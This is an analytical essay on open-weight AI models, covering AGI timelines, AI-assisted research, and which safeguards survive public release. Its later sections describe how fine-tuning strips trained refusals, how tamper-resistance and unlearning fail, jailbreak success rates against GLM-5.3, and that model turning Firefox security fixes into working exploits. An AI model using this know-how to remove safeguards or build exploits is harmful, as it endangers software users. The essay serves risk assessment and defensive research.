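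Chollet concluded that the models reapply patterns stored during training and cannot build a new method for an unfamiliar problem. For example, he said they could decode a message with its letters shifted three or five places along the alphabet, because such messages are common online, but failed when the shift was nine places.

He also said that OpenAI had "set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years", probably five to ten. He argued that it had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that the excitement it created about language models, which he called an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI, had drawn money and people away from everything else.

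These two reasons have opposite implications for open-weight models. A detailed paper such as DeepSeek's on R1 restores some of the sharing whose loss Chollet regretted. But a free language model may attract even more researchers to what he considers the wrong approach. Habibi found that language-model researchers became more active after Meta announced LLaMA, but could not tell what they would otherwise have worked on. If Chollet is right about language models, releasing good ones could delay AGI.

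Nobody can check the figure of five to ten years, because it depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had kept publishing. Chollet's evidence was his impression that AI advanced faster in 2015 and 2016, when about a thousandth as many people were working on it but exploring more directions.

Open weights can still help people find new ideas. In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize for solving ARC puzzles and required winners to publish their solutions. Entrants could not use the internet, which ruled out closed models, and had about seven minutes of computing time per puzzle on one old chip. Jack Cole had already solved about 35% of the puzzles by fine-tuning a small language model on each one during the test. Chollet thought this addressed a basic weakness of language models, which otherwise learn nothing new after training.

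Cole's method changes a model's weights, so it requires access to them. But his model had only 240 million parameters, so he didn't need one near the frontier. People looking for new ideas may also need more than weights. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that science needs truly open-source models.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released Llama, has also called language models an off-ramp. He argues that predicting text does not teach a machine how the physical world behaves or how to plan. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that predict a summary of what will happen next instead of every detail. In simplified form, training reduces this error:

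error = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

Here *x* could be the start of a video and *y* the rest of it. *E* turns each part into a short list of numbers, and *P* predicts the second list from the first. The system can then ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company to pursue this approach. He strongly supported Meta's open releases, but if he is right about language models, releasing their weights contributes little to the research still needed. He could be right about the physical world and still be surprised by AGI, because an AI could do most intellectual work without being good at controlling a robot.

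### How Chollet's view has changed

In the 2024 interview, Patel asked whether a score of 80% on ARC would mean AI was on track for AGI. Chollet answered "quite possibly, yes", though he wanted to see it from a model not trained to anticipate the test. OpenAI's o3 passed 80% that December, using a lot of computing power. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough but considered it a different kind of system from earlier language models.

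By 2025, The Decoder reported, Chollet was describing a shift to "test-time adaptation", in which a system changes itself to solve a new problem. He had not changed his mind about making models bigger, and wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) that pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization". He did not withdraw his claim that secrecy had slowed progress in either statement.

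Chollet also made harder puzzles, which require solvers to combine several ideas. o3 scored only 1% to 2% on them in 2025, but GPT-5.5 scored 79% in CAISI's 2026 comparison. A third version measures how efficiently an agent explores an unfamiliar environment, according to Summify's summary of his 2026 talk. Replacing the test each time makes his view harder to refute. His view would still be seriously weakened if a language model trained in the usual way matched people on a new kind of test the first time it encountered one.

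### Can language models produce new knowledge?

In 2024 Chollet described language models as "very much limited to fetching" solutions from their training data. Even Patel thought they were still too small to come up with new theorems. In 2026 language models came up with new theorems several times. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026).

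On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI covered the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

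Claude could not have retrieved this proof, because nobody had written one. Claude presumably combined known techniques in new ways, but mathematicians do that too, and Chollet himself told Patel that proving a theorem involves a lot of pattern matching. So the claim that language models cannot produce new knowledge is wrong.

A narrower version of Chollet's argument still holds. He credits the success of coding agents to rewards a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Lean provides the same kind of check for proofs, but most intellectual work has no equivalent. No program can confirm that a business plan is sound or that a historian has explained a war correctly.

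But checking alone does not explain the results. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that another of the year's discoveries, made with Anthropic's Fable, was easy to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

All three discoveries came from closed models, so they are not evidence that open weights speed up research. But Lean is free software, and volunteers maintain its large library of proved theorems. Even openly shared work that isn't about AI can help a leading laboratory.

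### If scaffolding and experiment are the obstacle

Some people on internet forums think AGI is close and mostly requires the right scaffolding. If they are right, free weights would bring it much closer, because far more people could afford to experiment. One forum writer gave Connor Leahy as an example of someone who believes this. Leahy founded EleutherAI, an online community that built open language models, and later ran Conjecture, an AI safety company that does not publish its models.

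Leahy's own statements match only part of that description. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he described AutoGPT, an agent program that gave GPT-4 a goal and prompted it for a plan. GPT-4 chose an action, such as a web search, and AutoGPT carried it out, then prompted GPT-4 with the results to choose the next one. AutoGPT also kept notes so that GPT-4 could refer to earlier findings. Leahy said that systems of this type were "the way I expect the world to end" and that the remaining work was "just engineering at this point".

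But he also said that these agents were not yet intelligent or coherent enough to be that dangerous. He expected models to keep improving with more data and computing power, so he was counting on better models as well as better scaffolding. He brought up open-source AI to argue that nobody could switch off systems running on hobbyists' computers worldwide. He did not argue in the interview that releasing weights would hasten AGI.

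A simple calculation shows why scaffolding could matter so much. If an agent completes each step of a task with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

chance of success = pⁿ

With a 98% success rate per step, an agent finishes a 100-step task 13% of the time. If better scaffolding catches enough mistakes to raise the rate to 99.5%, the agent finishes 61% of the time with the same model. Real steps differ in difficulty, and agents can recover from some errors, but small gains in reliability still add up over long tasks.

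In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), all at Google, take this idea further and suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. With open weights, outsiders could study how agents should divide work and check one another. But a large society of agents would need many chips, so those outsiders could soon run into the computing-power obstacle.

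The history of agents gives mixed evidence. AutoGPT was public in early 2023, and more than two years of public experiments with scaffolding followed. Yet in October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, still thought that agents would need another decade. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that two months later he tried new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The models had also improved by then, so his change of mind does not show whether scaffolding or better models mattered more.

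Researchers could separate the effects of better models and better scaffolding by running old models in new scaffolding and new models in old scaffolding. If a new model did almost as well in a simple AutoGPT-style loop as in the best modern scaffolding, then scaffolding would be a much smaller obstacle than proponents of this view assume.

### If AI systems do the research

AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. Anyone with enough chips could then run many copies of an open-weight model to do AI research, and progress might depend less on how many human experts a company can hire.

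AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which takes the figure from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google DeepMind reports that the share of code changes mostly written by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, though people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. Decrypt reported that the company's internal measure of capability had kept rising at a steady rate, so the company had seen no significant speed-up in its overall progress.

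The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on November 29. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The company had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that AI now helps design architectures, adjust training settings, generate data and find faults. He adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

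The October report and the interview may both be accurate. Research often gets harder as people use up the easier discoveries, so AI's help could have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Coding is also only part of research. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes coding five times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.3 times as fast. The other 70%, which includes waiting for experiments to finish, still takes as long as before.

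Experts disagree about what will happen as AI takes over more of the remaining work. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, some observers expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see AI as one more software tool. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with one of the workshop's conclusions, that automated research could give whoever does it an advantage that compounds quickly.

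There is much less public evidence about research by open-weight models. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to study model architectures. If true, this suggests that Alibaba found Claude more useful for this work than its own Qwen models. In Karpathy's AutoResearch system, an AI agent improved his hand-tuned training settings overnight. He imagines strangers combining their computers to run many such experiments, as volunteers already do to study how proteins fold. Open weights would suit such a project because every volunteer could run the same model, and the agents could examine and retrain the model they run on.

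Even with open weights, the number of AI researchers a company could run would depend on its chips. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same model, and the experiments those copies designed would also need some of the chips. The leader would probably have a better model too. Open weights might therefore help followers catch up without speeding up the leader, unless the followers published new discoveries.

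If AI took over nearly all the steps that still need human guidance but DeepMind's progress stayed on its old trend for another year or two, that would count against this view. Either AI would be a poor substitute for human researchers, or something else, such as a chip shortage, would be holding progress back.

### Why "AI 2027" left open models out

"AI 2027", the best-known story about automated research, barely mentions open models. Published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, it follows a fictional American company whose AI systems speed up its research until they far surpass people, while a Chinese company races to catch up. Dickson (2025), in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, objected that strong open models already existed and that their developers intended to release more.

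Dickson noted that the scenario used the term "open source" only once, in passing. The scenario's most alarming model appears in early 2028. If open models stayed a year behind, anyone could have an equally capable one by early 2029, including people who would run it without safeguards. Dickson thought a believable scenario had to include this or explain why it would not happen.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on "AI 2027", replied that he and his co-authors had limited space and had thought about open models only a little. He agreed that a minor laboratory might release an equivalent of the leader's early-2027 model in 2028. But he argued that by then the leader would have many superintelligent systems, which could find and stop most people who misused the released model. He wrote that a year is already a long time in AI, but "during the intelligence explosion it ...". He said he was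 not confident and encouraged Dickson to write an alternative scenario.

Kokotajlo's answer depends on how fast AI speeds up research:

gap in today's months of progress = lag in months × speed-up of the leader's research

If AI made the leader's research ten times faster, an open model that trails by four months would be missing as much progress as now takes 40 months. A model that far behind might add little to the leader's research, even if it was very useful to everyone else.

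Dickson asked for evidence that progress would speed up so much, and Kokotajlo pointed to the project's own research on the question. He knew of no survey of experts and would not have trusted one, because he thought few people had considered the subject seriously. If progress speeds up only slightly, open models stay close to the frontier and Dickson's objection is much stronger.

Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario, expected governments to intervene. His Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that once AI masters hacking, governments will restrict open-source models unless developers can guarantee that nobody can train them to hack. By December 2026 the best closed models were very good at hacking, but companies in both China and the United States were still releasing model weights.

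The lag has also been shorter than the year Dickson assumed, although research has not yet sped up as Kokotajlo expects. If the leaders' research became ten times faster and open developers cut their lag to a few weeks, perhaps by using their own AI researchers, his reason for leaving them out would no longer hold.

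## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public?

No developer can yet guarantee that nobody will train its open-weight model to hack, a guarantee Scott Alexander expected governments to require. Most protections around a hosted model are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. Refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, has held up best in tests.

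### What a downloader can leave out

A company that hosts a model normally combines several protections because each misses some misuse. The table shows what happens to each one when someone runs the weights on a private computer.

| Protection on a hosted model | What it does | On a downloader's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Make the model decline harmful requests | Present at first, but removable |
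| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and answers | Absent unless the downloader installs them |
| Monitoring | Lets the company notice patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Identity checks and account bans | Keep out known or suspected abusers | There is no account to close |
| Corrections | Fix a fault for every user at once | The downloader can ignore them |
| Withdrawal | Ends everyone's access | Impossible |

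A filter is often a second, smaller model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Some developers publish a filter with their weights. This helps a business that wants its customer service assistant to respond appropriately, but someone who wants to misuse the model can run it without the filter.

Developers teach refusals during post-training, and the same kind of training can reverse them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, acknowledges that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records would need to test its safety again. Developers encourage this kind of adaptation. Muse Spark Open, for example, came with software for fine-tuning it (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2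 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

Few people have the hardware to retrain a very large model, but one skilled team can remove its refusals and publish the altered model for everyone else. A developer therefore has to plan for the most capable group that might tamper with its model, even if very few users would ever try.

The "safety gap" is the difference in a model's dangerous ability with and without its safeguards. The framework cites evidence that this gap grows as models get larger. Removing refusals from a small model may still leave it giving useless answers because it knows little, while removing them from a large model may expose a lot of knowledge.

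### Keeping dangerous material out of training

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK's AISI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on all the data, and others on data without material that could help someone make a biological weapon.

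The filter first used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents that might be dangerous, and a small language model then selected which of those to remove. Because the slower model checked only the suspicious documents, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models scored much lower than unfiltered models on tests of the dangerous subjects and just as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing post-training methods.

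This is a strong result, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. A well-funded group could collect more text and train for longer. The models were also small. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger, and a model of that size might infer some of the missing knowledge from the related science left in its training data.

Filtering also did not stop the models in the study from using dangerous material that appeared in the prompt, as it would if an agent found it through a web search. Filtering still removes some of the help a model could have given, because the user must first find the right documents. But it offers less protection when the material is easy to find or as search tools improve.

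Hacking skills are harder to filter out of a model than biology knowledge. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

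The likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general skill. To break into a program, a model has to read code, notice mistakes and keep trying different approaches. It needs the same abilities to repair software, which is one of the main things customers pay for. A developer can remove articles about attacks from the training data, but removing material about programming would ruin the product. Laboratory work on dangerous viruses depends more on specialised facts, which appear in fewer documents.

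Moonshot's 81% figure also applies to the model as released. Someone with the weights could train it on the kind of material Moonshot removed, and a model that already programs well might learn it quickly. Filtering also has a drawback for defenders, since a company testing the security of its own network would want the stronger model.

Developers also don't know exactly what to remove because, according to the framework, researchers have not established which training documents produce which abilities. The framework still ranks filtering among the most durable defences available and recommends combining it with others.

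### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to train a model so that attempts to remove its safeguards fail. A well-known version appears in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, checks how much dangerous ability the attack recovers, and adjusts the original weights to make the next attack less successful. In simplified form, training tries to reduce:

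D(A(W)) + λ × L(W)

Here *W* is the model's weights, and *A(W)* is what those weights become after a simulated attack. *D* measures how dangerous the attacked model is, and *L* measures how many errors the original model makes on ordinary tasks. The developer chooses λ according to how much ordinary performance matters. If λ is too small, the model resists attacks but becomes less useful.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. But a developer using this method can simulate only some of the attacks people might try, so a model can become very good at resisting those and remain vulnerable to others.

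In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues independently re-tested two leading defences. A safeguard that had seemed durable in the original tests could fail after small changes to how they ran the attack. In some cases, repeating the attack with different random choices was enough. They concluded that such tests can easily make a defence look stronger than it is.

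Researchers have had similar trouble with "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. According to the framework, existing methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In one study, researchers recovered the supposedly erased knowledge by training a model on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject. This helps explain why filtering did better in O'Brien and colleagues' comparison, since a model needs less training to recover hidden knowledge than to learn it for the first time.

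Some newer methods are meant to combine the durability of filtering with the convenience of training a single model. One is to steer dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the network during pre-training. The developer could then leave that part out of the public download and keep the complete model for approved customers. Researchers have shown this only in small models. Others have proposed encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved chips, but nobody has demonstrated that on a model near the frontier. It would also remove much of the freedom that makes people want open weights.

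### Testing before a release that nobody can undo

Because these defences are unreliable, a lot depends on what developers find out before they publish the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three common ways to test for dangerous abilities. Automated tests give the model questions or tasks and score the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. In uplift trials, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and without it.

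Test results depend on which attacker the testers have in mind. An experienced virologist may learn nothing from a model that greatly helps a beginner, and a group with years to prepare can use a less reliable model than someone working alone for a week. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, including technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise, two companies can test for the same danger and get results that nobody can compare.

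An open-weight developer also has to test versions of the model that do not exist yet. Ordinary tests measure how the released model behaves, which gives only a minimum estimate of what someone could make it do. To get closer to the maximum, the developer can work in a secure setting to remove the safeguards and train the model to be as dangerous as possible. The framework calls this step necessary before an open release. It also recommends a lower limit on acceptable ability for open models than for hosted ones, since hosted models have other protections.

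David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. A host can respond to such doubt by monitoring how people use the model.

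Suppose testers miss a dangerous ability and someone discovers it two months after release. If the weights are private, the model's host can withdraw it that day, and attackers will have had the ability for two months. If the weights are public, attackers keep the ability until defenders fix whatever weakness it exploits. If the fix comes two years after release, attackers will have had the ability for twelve times as long as with the hosted model.

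This is the main argument for releasing a model in stages. If the developer in the example had offered the model only through its own service for the first two months, it would have learned of the problem before publishing the weights. The framework sorts models into three groups: those safe enough to publish, those that should have a staged or restricted release, and those whose release the developer should suspend. A model can move into the last group after its weights are out, when the developer can no longer suspend the release.

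### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran one of the most thorough public tests of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed a skilled attacker with a large computing budget would obtain the model, and tried to do what that attacker would do.

The researchers trained versions of gpt-oss for two kinds of misuse. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking competition problems in an environment where it could write and run code. They compared the altered models with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model at the time.

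The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of capability in both subjects. The company's safety policy requires stronger protections at that level. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make was weaker than o3, gpt-oss was probably below that level too.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. The researchers concluded that it might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models do, but would not greatly advance what the most capable open models can do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

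On one biology test, which covered practical laboratory skills, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, according to Zhang. The best open and closed models on that test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss, which supports the claim that releasing gpt-oss added little. It also means OpenAI's case relied partly on other companies having already published models with similar abilities.

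If every developer reasons this way, releases that each look unimportant can add up to a large increase in danger. The framework therefore advises developers to periodically review the total change as well as the risk each release adds.

A worst-case test can also go out of date. OpenAI measured what its own researchers could get from gpt-oss with the methods and tools of 2025. The weights will still be available when training methods, search tools and agent software have improved, and someone may then get more out of them. OpenAI's method is still much more informative than testing whether the released model refuses harmful requests, because it measures what the model can do once the refusals are gone.

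### What Meta disclosed about its open models

Meta gave a much shorter account when it announced Muse Spark Open in October 2026. It said it had given the model extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the safeguards were strong in every category it measured. The model also met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* says applies to both open and hosted releases. The announcement referred readers to a separate document for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report later.

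The announcement does not mention training a deliberately dangerous version of the model, which OpenAI did with its own. This matters because the safety of Meta's hosted models depends partly on protections outside the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers an earlier, hosted version of the model. Meta could not rule out that this version, before protections were added, posed a high risk in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. It judged the risk to be moderate or lower once several layers of protection were in place.

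Muse Spark Open is based on the next version, 1.2, and anyone who downloads it can leave out any safeguard that is not part of the weights. Extra safety training may make the open model better at refusing harmful requests, but tampering could undo that training. Meta may have tested for this and found good results, but its announcement does not mention this. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities or because it declines to use them.

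Meta's reasoning is easier to follow for Muse Glimmer, the small open model it released in August. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces Meta's model card, which describes the model and its tests. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Glimmer scored 37%. Two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, scored 43.5% and 33.7%, and the much larger Kimi K3 scored 48%. Glimmer also scored below K3 on the card's other five chemistry and biology tests. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible.

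Meta did not report separate tests of Glimmer's hacking risk. It inferred that the risk was moderate or lower because Glimmer is generally weaker than the original Muse Spark, which had received that rating. This inference is reasonable for a small model distilled from a larger one, but it would not work for a company's strongest model, because the company has no stronger model whose rating could serve as an upper limit.

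### What Chinese developers publish

The leading Chinese developers also differ in how much they disclose. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because it was concerned that people could use the model for harm as well as good. Approved security companies tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai gave more users access through its service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations. The framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI explains this approach and recommends that other developers consider similar steps, but it gives no test results for GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show how dangerous the evaluators found the model.

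In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that people could get around the model's refusals, that better reasoning could make the resulting harmful advice more practical, and that fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections further. The paper was peer-reviewed, which is unusual for a leading language model. But the weights had been public for eight months by the time it was published, so the review could not affect the decision to release them.

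Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how much one safeguard achieved. Most companies report only the final score, so readers cannot tell whether filtering did anything. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, compared with at least two months for Muse Spark 1.2. Hosted use before release gives a developer time to notice misuse, although companies also have commercial reasons to delay, and 12 days is not long to find a rare problem.

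Chinese companies do not consistently disclose less than American ones. Moonshot published the measured effect of its main safeguard against hacking, while Meta's announcement gave only conclusions. OpenAI's study is still the most complete of these accounts, but it covers a model that is more than a year old and much weaker than today's best open models.

### Hosted safeguards fail too

Supporters of open weights point out that hosted models are not secure either. Meta acknowledges in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that the hosted model was still vulnerable to people who kept changing their requests until one got past its safeguards, and to instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Meta says many comparable models have these weaknesses.

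Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its ban and distill its models. If that is right, account bans have failed as well, and criminals could get around them the same way. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can weaken its refusals even though the customer never receives the weights.

Failures like these can matter more than failures in open models. The best hosted models are more capable, so someone who bypasses their safeguards may get better help than an open model could give with no safeguards. Comparing a tampered-with open model to a hosted model that always refuses is therefore misleading.

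Getting past a hosted model's safeguards is usually less useful to an attacker than having the weights. The attacker may need a new workaround for each kind of request, and the company may notice and close the account. Someone who removes an open model's refusals can use the altered version privately for as long as they like.

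## How much danger does an open release add?

A criminal who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model gains little if a search engine or an older model would have helped just as much. The danger that a release adds, which researchers call marginal risk, therefore depends on what people could do without it. The evidence of marginal risk is strongest for fake sexual images, and in 2026 it became much stronger for hacking. The evidence is still unclear for biological weapons.

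### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that most warnings about open models had not properly compared their risks with those that exist without them. For example, a model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little danger if Wikipedia has the same facts.

Suppose that criminals carry out 1,000 successful email frauds a year with existing tools, and 1,100 after a new open-weight model comes out. The model's marginal risk is 100 frauds a year. But if criminals could have carried out 1,080 by getting past the safeguards of a closed version, publishing the weights accounts for only 20 of the extra 100. Someone deciding whether to offer the model at all would need to consider the full 100, while someone deciding only whether to publish its weights would consider the 20.

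Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates how much of the harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make things worse, considers how easily people could defend themselves, and states the remaining uncertainties. The researchers checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found that six did not fully cover them. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown how much of it came from open models.

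The researchers tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for one of them, the use of open models to find flaws in software. Hackers already had automated tools for this, no criminals were known to have succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find the flaws first.

They judged the added danger considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make such images with photo-editing software, but doing so took skill. Once someone has fine-tuned an open image generator to depict a particular person, anyone can use it, often on a laptop or phone. Social networks can remove the pictures, and websites can refuse to host the fine-tuned models, but nobody can withdraw the original generators.

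The conclusion about software flaws assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that improved models would not greatly change the balance between them. Those assumptions were reasonable in early 2024 but are less so now that models can build working attacks with little help.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

Small marginal risks can add up. Suppose ten open-weight models come out one after another, and each makes some kind of attack 5% more common than before. Every developer can truthfully say that its release added only 5%, but together the ten have made the attack 63% more common. Bengio and colleagues warn of this in their 2026 report, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the situation to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up.

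Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It generally favours measuring marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, but notes that nobody has settled which AI systems to include in the baseline. If a company may include models it expects its rivals to release, every company can excuse a reckless release by predicting that its rivals will be reckless too.

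Google DeepMind's safety framework already lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI also based its case for publishing gpt-oss partly on what other open models could do.

Measuring against a fixed date, such as the start of 2023, would give the total increase in danger from open releases since then. A developer deciding about one model needs the marginal figure, the danger added by that model alone, because withholding an eleventh model would not undo the first ten releases. Someone making rules for the whole industry also needs the total, because those rules could affect all the later releases at once.

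### Turning security fixes into attacks

Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's source code before users receive them in an update. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who still have the old version, though until recently this took an expert.

In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes to create working exploits (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

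The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a copy of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that users had not yet received, then let it work unaided for up to 48 hours, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a report on a German technology site. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that would send the attacker a copy of a file from a visitor's computer, even if the visitor clicked on nothing. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords.

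GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Its fastest attempt took about 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first attack.

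For the most recent versions of Firefox, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw, and it found one by itself in every attempt. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because an attempt with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

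Closed models could do this kind of work before open ones could. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) covered Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox fixes. That success rate is not comparable with Epoch's, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch counted browser versions. The larger difference is that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3.

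The danger in Epoch's tests came partly from the companies hosting the model, not only from its open weights. The researchers paid hosting companies to run GLM-5.3, and none of the companies, including Z.ai, blocked them. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. A host with better monitoring might have stopped them. Publishing the weights makes the problem permanent, because stricter hosts cannot stop people who run private copies.

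Defenders can respond by shortening the patch gap. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit and users get the fix after seven, the attacker has five days to use it. If a router gets the fix after two months, the attacker has about 58 days. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but updates for routers and phones can take weeks or months. KIberblick reports that these slower updates worry the researchers most.

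Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can send them to users, and not to publish several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping source code secret may not help for long, because Mythos Preview also built eight complete exploits from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is private. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

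### What happened after GLM-5.3 came out

Z.ai said it had not expected GLM-5.3's hacking skills to improve so quickly. According to the *GLM-5.3* model page, the model scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of building exploits, even though the two share the same base and all the gains came from post-training.

The release alarmed Anthropic's researchers. Their paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open models, but Epoch met no refusals at all, which supports the paper's main point.

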